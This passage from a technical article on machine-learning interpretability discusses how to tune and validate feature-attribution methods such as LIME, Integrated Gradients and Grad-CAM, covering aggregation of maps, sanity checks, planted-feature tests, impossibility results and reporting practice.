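Many attribution methods guarantee that the attributions add up to the model's full output, but a solved explanation doesn't. Suppose the perturbations for the three-feature model remove either one or two features, with all six possibilities equally likely. The formula gives attributions of 1.5, 1.5 and 2, with an infidelity of 1.67. The Shapley values of 2.5, 2.5 and 3 have a much worse infidelity of 4.17, but they add up to the full output of 8, while the solved attributions add up to only 5. Beam search loses even more information because it returns only a ranking, so a reader can't tell whether the first word mattered slightly more than the second or ten times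 more.

Direct search can also exploit flaws in the score more easily. A search over LIME's kernel width adjusts one number, while beam search chooses among $10^{17}$ possible orderings of the words in a single sentence. Some of the shortened sentences it tries will be unlike anything in the model's training data, and an abnormal output on one of them can determine the ranking. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem and covers similar searches for small sets of words.

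Zhou and Shah looked for signs of such exploitation and found little. They measured what share of the words had to be deleted, in order of importance, before the predicted class changed. The share was 25.2 per cent for beam search and 28.1 per cent for LIME. When they added random noise to the rankings, the beam search explanation lost quality slightly faster than the others but remained better. But these checks are not very independent, because they also delete words from the same sentences and run the same model.

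In a stronger check, Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, inserted text that revealed the label, and trained new classifiers that had to rely on it. When they inserted a sentence only into positive reviews, beam search placed 92 per cent of the inserted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes had a telltale sentence, beam search placed 67 per cent there and LIME 72 per cent. In the first case, deleting the sentence makes a positive review look like a negative one, so the score measures exactly what the classifier learned. In the second, deletion never produces a typical review of the other class.

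A 16-person study by Yeh and colleagues has a similar limitation. Participants had to work out whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the infidelity-minimising explanation and 53 per cent with Integrated Gradients. But the perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, and the caption filled one half, so the infidelity score was already based on the distinction that participants had to make.

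### Combining maps with optimised weights

Someone with several plausible settings can also keep them all and combine the maps. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, give each of $k$ maps a weight and solve for the best weights for each prediction:

$$\min_{w}\ Q\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,a^{(i)}\Bigr), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

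$Q$ can be infidelity, average sensitivity (with squared distances) or a sum of the two. Each is an average of squared errors, so standard software can find the global minimum.

The constraints allow a weight of 1 on one map and 0 on the rest, so the best combination can't score worse than the best single map. It scores better when the maps make different errors. Suppose hiding a region lowers the output by 4, and two maps predict drops of 2 and 8. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 predict exactly 4. If the maps predicted 6 and 8, both too high, combining them would gain nothing, because the best weighting would put all the weight on the first.

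The guarantee covers only the perturbations used to fit the weights, but Decker and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall on new perturbations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples used for fitting. In an experiment on ImageNet images, they combined seven methods, fitting the weights on 50 samples and measuring infidelity on 200 new ones.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
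|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Optimised weights lowered infidelity by 7 to 13 per cent compared with the best single method, while the plain average never beat that method. In a separate test with gradient-based methods, weights fitted for average sensitivity lowered it by 15 to 32 per cent. Weights fitted for one criterion may not improve others. On VGG-16, weights fitted for infidelity gave an average sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the 0.515 of Guided Backpropagation alone.

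Fitting the weights took about a second per image for infidelity and 8 to 37 seconds for sensitivity, which also requires running every method on the noisy copies.

The same procedure can replace a search over one method's settings. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, using two ways of grouping pixels and three strengths of a penalty that shortens the explanation. The versions with the strongest penalty got more weight when the object was small than when it was large. Adapting to object size in this way is sensible, and it isn't possible with a fixed penalty. The experiment measured the weights but not how much the LIME maps improved.

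This approach has two practical drawbacks. The weights often varied between images across the whole range from 0 to 1, so one heatmap may come mostly from Grad-CAM and the next from SmoothGrad. Comparing such heatmaps is as risky as comparing maps tuned separately for each input. Decker and colleagues also take the absolute values of the attributions before combining them, which discards their signs.

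### Penalising disagreement

A simpler approach uses a fixed formula for every pixel. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) combined seven methods on a ResNet-18. They took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's attributions across the seven maps, and applied the formulas that a Bayesian search uses to pick its next trial. Despite the title, they didn't run such a search.

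The most successful formula was $\mu - 0.5\sigma$, which lowers the score of pixels on which the methods disagree. A pixel with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.50 and ranks below one with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.55.

The gain over a plain average was small. The insertion score rose from 0.381 to 0.390 on ImageNet and from 0.674 to 0.680 on traffic signs, and the deletion score hardly changed. The factor of 0.5 is itself a setting that Mahlau and Nolde tuned on ImageNet. Expected improvement, another formula from Bayesian search, did worse than the plain average, with an insertion score of 0.340.

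Scaling the maps first mattered as well. Without it, one method with large raw values dominated the average.

### What an average can hide

Averaging works best for random seeds, because every run estimates the same map and the errors partly cancel. It is less suitable for settings that control numerical error. For example, the average of a 5-step and a 200-step Integrated Gradients map is usually worse than the 200-step map alone.

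When a setting changes what an attribution score measures, averaging across settings may produce a score for something nobody wanted to measure. In the one-variable example from the first section, baselines of 0 and 1 gave Integrated Gradients scores of 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is the correct score for a baseline of 0.5. A reader who sees only the average can't recover either original score.

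Averages can also hide a factor completely. Suppose a loan applicant's income counts 2 points against her when she is compared with approved applicants, and 2 points in her favour when she is compared with all applicants. The average is zero, so income seems irrelevant, though it matters in both comparisons.

Optimised weights don't solve this problem, because maps tend to get better infidelity scores when their baseline matches the fill value used in the score. If the user has a particular mixture of baselines in mind, it is legitimate to average over that mixture, as expected gradients does. Otherwise it is better to show the maps separately.

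### Training a network to explain

A weighted average can't contain a pattern that is missing from all the maps it combines. A neural network has no such limit. Mamalakis, Mamalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Solving the enigma*, trained an "explanation optimizer" that takes the maps from eight attribution methods, along with their weighted average, and produces a new map. It minimises

$$-0.5\,M_{\text{faith}} + 0.3\,M_{\text{complex}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{sim}},$$

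where $M_{\text{faith}}$ is faithfulness correlation, $M_{\text{complex}}$ is the entropy of the map, and $L_{\text{sim}}$ rises as the new map departs from the weighted average. Mamalakis and colleagues added the last term partly to prevent trivial solutions such as random noise. Its presence suggests that the two quality scores alone weren't enough to keep the maps meaningful.

The optimizer was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs and on brain scans, where a classifier detects whether a fold called the paracingulate sulcus is present. On the photographs, its faithfulness correlation was about 0.17, against 0.07 for the best single method. The abstract reports a 63 per cent improvement, but these two figures imply more than 140 per cent. Entropy fell only from 9.38 to 9.34. A uniform map of a 32×32 image has an entropy of 10 bits, so if these values are in bits, the maps were still spread over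 most of the picture.

None of the eight methods was tuned for these scores, so the comparison favours the trained network. Mamalakis and colleagues also found that linear combinations did no better than the individual methods, which seems to conflict with Decker and colleagues' results. The two studies used different scores and fitted their weights differently. Decker and colleagues' gains in faithfulness correlation were also modest for the convolutional networks, for example from 0.459 to 0.481 on ResNet-18.

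The bigger worry is that an explainer trained on hundreds of brain scans, which are all laid out alike, could learn where the fold usually lies and highlight that area whatever the classifier used. Mamalakis and colleagues count it as a strength that their optimizer's maps highlight the expected anatomy, but an explainer that had only learned the fold's usual position would do the same. Their maps also have twice the resolution of the classifier's input. The classifier never received detail that fine, so the extra detail can't be evidence of what it relied on.

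Learned attribution methods also have settings to choose. *Matryoshka attribution*, which attributes a language model's outputs to its internal parts, lists an optimiser, a learning rate and a number of training examples for each learned method. For one method, the learning rate is 0.05 with Adam and 3 with plain gradient descent. The LRP-based methods in the same list have no such entries.

### Tuning the network until the explanations agree

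Someone still designing the network can change it instead of the explanation. In *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025) add agreement between attribution methods to the objective for tuning a network's size, training time and other hyperparameters. To measure agreement, they average each method's attributions over the dataset, rank the features, and calculate the mean rank correlation between Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value) and Kernel SHAP.

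They tested this on California house prices, with eight input features. One search minimised prediction error alone. Another gave error and agreement equal weight, and a third converted both to a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them.

| Objective | Agreement, validation data | Agreement, test data | Squared error, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.524 | 0.826 | 0.266 |
| Error and agreement, equal weight | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.359 |
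| Error and agreement, rescaled | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.346 |

Agreement became almost perfect, but the test error rose by 30 to 35 per cent. The measure can also be unstable. In the first row, the same network scored 0.524 on one set of houses and 0.826 on another. This may be because positive and negative attributions cancel when averaged over many houses, which leaves some features near zero with an almost arbitrary rank.

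Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein say that agreement between explanations doesn't measure whether they are correct. Two explanations can also disagree without either being wrong. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are exact, but they divide the same output by different rules.

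For a linear network, all three methods give identical attributions if they share a baseline. A search for agreement may therefore just favour networks that are closer to linear. Near-linearity can make a network easier to explain, but it doesn't support Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein's assumption that agreement is a sign of meaningful patterns rather than spurious ones, because the methods would also agree perfectly on a linear network that predicted prices from a leaked identification number.

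Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. With a baseline of zero, all three would assign no importance to the fatal blood-sugar reading of zero described earlier, and their agreement would make the mistake look more convincing.

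## Testing whether a tuned explanation is better

A search always returns a top-scoring setting, even if all the settings it tried are equally good. Showing that a tuned setting is better requires evidence that the search did not use. The table lists six tests in the order to run them.

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Score the setting on inputs not used for tuning | it won by luck |
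| 2. Score it with a different faithfulness measure | it exploits a quirk of the objective |
| 3. Compare it with the default and with rivals tuned on the same budget | it got more tuning than its rivals |
| 4. Repeat the search with new seeds and tuning inputs | each search picks a different setting |
| 5. Randomise the network's weights | the heatmap hardly depends on the network |
| 6. Explain a network with a known answer | the heatmap scores well but highlights the wrong thing |

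### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose that 100 settings are equally good, that scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the search averages over 64 images. Each setting's average score has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{64} = 0.025$. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring setting should look about 0.063 better than average by luck alone. This gap would be 0.038 with 10 settings and 0.081 with 1,000.

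That calculation assumes independent errors, but settings scored on the same images share some of them. If three quarters of the variance comes from images that are easy or hard for every setting, only the remaining quarter can affect how the settings rank. That quarter has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the expected luck halves to about 0.031. Scores for similar settings, such as noise levels of 10 and 11 per cent, also tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

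Held-out images remove the bias because they had no influence on the choice, so the winner's expected advantage in this example drops to zero. The new estimate is still noisy. Over 64 images, the difference between the tuned and default scores has a standard error of about 0.018, so a true gain of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed.

Reusing the held-out images can easily spoil them. Scoring five finalists on them and keeping the best reintroduces a bias of about 0.015. Returning to the search after a disappointing result turns them into tuning images. Related inputs, such as slices of one patient's scan, should all go on the same side of the split.

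### A second measure and equal budgets

A setting can score well on new images because of a quirk of the objective, such as the network's reaction to grey squares. A second measure can reveal this if it differs enough from the first. AOPC cannot serve as a check on deletion, because the two always agree. Deletion is also not an independent check after a search on ABPC, which includes deletion as one of its parts.

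Deletion with another fill value tests the same claim about the network, so a real improvement should still appear. Insertion and infidelity test other claims, so a worse score on those may be a trade-off, and the user has to decide whether it matters for the intended use.

Gevaert and colleagues distinguish scores that need only a finished heatmap from scores that require running the attribution method again. Deletion, insertion and infidelity are in the first group, so anyone who saves the heatmaps can compute them later. Maximum sensitivity is in the second because it needs new explanations of altered images. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another, so a hospital that tunes on scans from one machine should repeat the test when it buys a different one.

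For a fair comparison, rival methods need tuning too. Suppose method A scores 0.60 by default and 0.70 after tuning, while method B scores 0.65 and 0.75. Comparing tuned A with untuned B makes A look better by 0.05, although B is ahead by 0.05 whether both are tuned or both are left at their defaults. The EVO-LRP comparison has this weakness.

The same budget can mean the same number of trials or the same number of network runs. If a LIME map takes 1,000 runs and a SmoothGrad map takes 50, equal computation gives SmoothGrad 20 times as many candidates (ignoring the computation used for scoring, and that a gradient takes more computation than a plain run). Either rule is defensible if the report states it. The score's settings must stay fixed, because Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that a different fill can reverse a ranking.

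### Repeating the search

A search may select different hyperparameters if it starts from another seed or uses other images. For a grid or random search, the user can estimate the effect of the images by resampling them, without running the network again. Gomez and Mouchère drew 5,000 bootstrap samples of their test images (random samples of the same size, with repeats allowed) to see how much their agreement statistic varied.

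Resampling the images can show whether one setting is clearly best. The user saves a table of scores with one row per image and one column per setting, draws 64 rows with repeats allowed, and records which setting scores best, then repeats the draw many times. If one setting wins 90 per cent of the draws, the choice hardly depends on which images were in the sample. If 30 settings share the wins, the search hasn't found a clear best setting.

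Bayesian and evolutionary searches need to be rerun, because they would have tried different candidates on different images. Resampling images also leaves the random seeds unchanged, so randomized methods such as LIME need some new runs as well.

If repeated runs select different hyperparameters, this does little harm as long as the heatmaps are similar. But if one run selects a 10-pixel patch and the next a 60-pixel patch, the objective can't distinguish between settings that address very different questions about the image. The user should then choose between them based on what they need the explanation for.

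### Randomising the weights

The next test checks that the heatmap depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, explained the same image again and compared the two heatmaps. An edge detector would fail this test because it draws the same outlines whatever the weights are.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers cumulatively from the output down to the input and, in separate runs, one layer at a time. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the cumulative version had 17 steps. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed.

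Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the absolute scores kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is also black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit stays visible.

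Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed high, close to that of the two failing methods, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. For a network trained this way, Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation.

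### What the randomisation test can't rank

Later work showed that a bigger change under randomisation doesn't mean a better explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that unrelated heatmaps have very low expected SSIM, so noise scores close to the best possible result. A search that minimised SSIM between the heatmaps before and after randomisation would tend to choose SmoothGrad with one sample over SmoothGrad with 800.

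A faithful heatmap should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers pass on no signal from a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant whatever weights the upper layers have. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left many class scores close to their old values, because skip connections carried the signal past it. The LRP heatmap also barely changed, as it should have.

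Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single neuron with two equally large groups of inputs, where every activation in the strong group is at least ten times any activation in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time.

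These effects help explain a conflict in Binder and colleagues' experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than the gradient methods did, but were clearly better at finding regions whose removal lowered the network's output. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass/fail test. They accept that hiding regions is also an imperfect test, but it at least uses the trained network that people will use.

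*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. It suggests that randomising the weights may make the network less smooth and the gradients noisier, which fits Binder and colleagues' concern.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two ways to fix sanity checks that randomise a network's parameters. One averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The other compares the heatmap's entropy before and after randomising the whole network, so it needs no similarity measure.

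The original test is more informative for a tuned setting if the user also compares two maps from the trained network, made with different seeds (or with slight input noise, if the method isn't random). If those two maps have a signed correlation of 0.9, and maps from the trained and randomised networks have a correlation of 0.1, the weights account for most of the change. If the correlations are 0.2 and 0.1, the method is too noisy for the test to show much.

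### Planting a known answer

A method that depends on the network can still produce similar heatmaps before and after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network may also respond to the digit. They therefore built tasks in which they knew what a trained network had to use.

In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The correct explanation of an image therefore depended on the network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the correct object for each network.

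Another task paired two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. Both methods again highlighted the correct photograph. This evidence is weaker, because the network reached only about 77 per cent accuracy and may not have ignored the other photograph completely. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the heatmaps from examples and reported no recovery rate. Still, their results are a reason not to reject Guided Backpropagation because of the randomisation test alone.

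A direct test of tuning would use such a network as follows:

1. Add a mark to the training images that reveals the label, and train the network.
2. Move the mark to other images and confirm that the predictions follow it.
3. Tune the attribution method on a faithfulness score, without using the position of the mark.
4. For every candidate setting, measure what share of the highest-scoring pixels lies on the mark.
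5. Check whether the settings with the best faithfulness scores also find the mark.

If the setting with the highest faithfulness score placed 45 per cent of its top pixels on the mark and a lower-scoring one placed 90 per cent there, the score would be a poor guide for this network.

The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Shah, who planted sentences in film reviews. Beam search found more of the planted words than LIME in one of their tests and fewer in the other. But beam search optimises the faithfulness score directly instead of choosing among an attribution method's settings, and Yona and Greenfeld ran no search. This evidence leaves open whether settings chosen by a faithfulness score also recover a planted feature.

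The planted feature should resemble what the user expects to find in real images. A small mark favours small occlusion patches, which gave blank maps for the large tennis ball. Adding a decoy mark unrelated to the label also helps, because a setting that highlights both marks is responding to their appearance and not to what the network uses.

### A limit that tuning can't remove

For some questions about a model, attributions are unreliable whatever the hyperparameters. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions such as whether slightly increasing a feature would increase the model's output. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only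 on that feature's own function.

An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models each have one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at $x=1$. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

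More integration steps wouldn't help, because 1 is the exact attribution. A baseline of 0.5 would separate these two models, but one could then draw another pair that agree at 0.5 and at 1. For any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. A coin flip also reaches 1.

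The theorem applies only if the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions like B, as moderately large ReLU networks are, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and it doesn't cover the plain gradient, which answers the question correctly for small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result, so these methods may do better on the networks people train in practice.

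Experiments on eight datasets suggest that attributions often don't predict how a network's output changes when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and altered one feature at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but it was often near chance with either. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was near chance, though this is a severe test because each feature was a single pixel.

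*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, claims a related limit for feature rankings when features are strongly correlated.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead of using an attribution method. Their reference answers used 20 altered copies of the input per feature, far fewer runs than a hyperparameter search needs. Checking many features jointly takes more runs. They estimate that about 20,000 are needed to detect whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output with over 90 per cent sensitivity, assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

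### What to report

Readers need enough information to repeat the search and to judge how much the choice mattered:

- **Search space:** every setting tuned, its range and scale, and the values of the settings left fixed.
- **Objective:** the score and all its own settings, with any weights used to combine scores.
- **Trials:** the search algorithm, the number of candidates, the stopping rule and the seeds, including searches that the user abandoned.
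- **Tuning inputs:** how many there were, how the user selected them, and how they differ from the test inputs.
- **Default scores:** the default and tuned results on the same held-out inputs, with the standard error of the difference.
- **Near-best settings:** how much the heatmaps vary among settings that score almost as well as the winner.

Papers can also report how closely the heatmaps from near-tied settings agree. Suppose 12 of 100 settings score within one standard error of the best. The user takes the top 10 per cent of pixels from each of the 12 heatmaps and averages the intersection over union across all pairs. Two random selections of that size would have an intersection over union of about 0.05. An average of 0.8 means that the 12 settings highlight nearly the same regions. If the average is 0.2, the paper should show several of the heatmaps, because the scores give no good reason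 to prefer the one the search returned.
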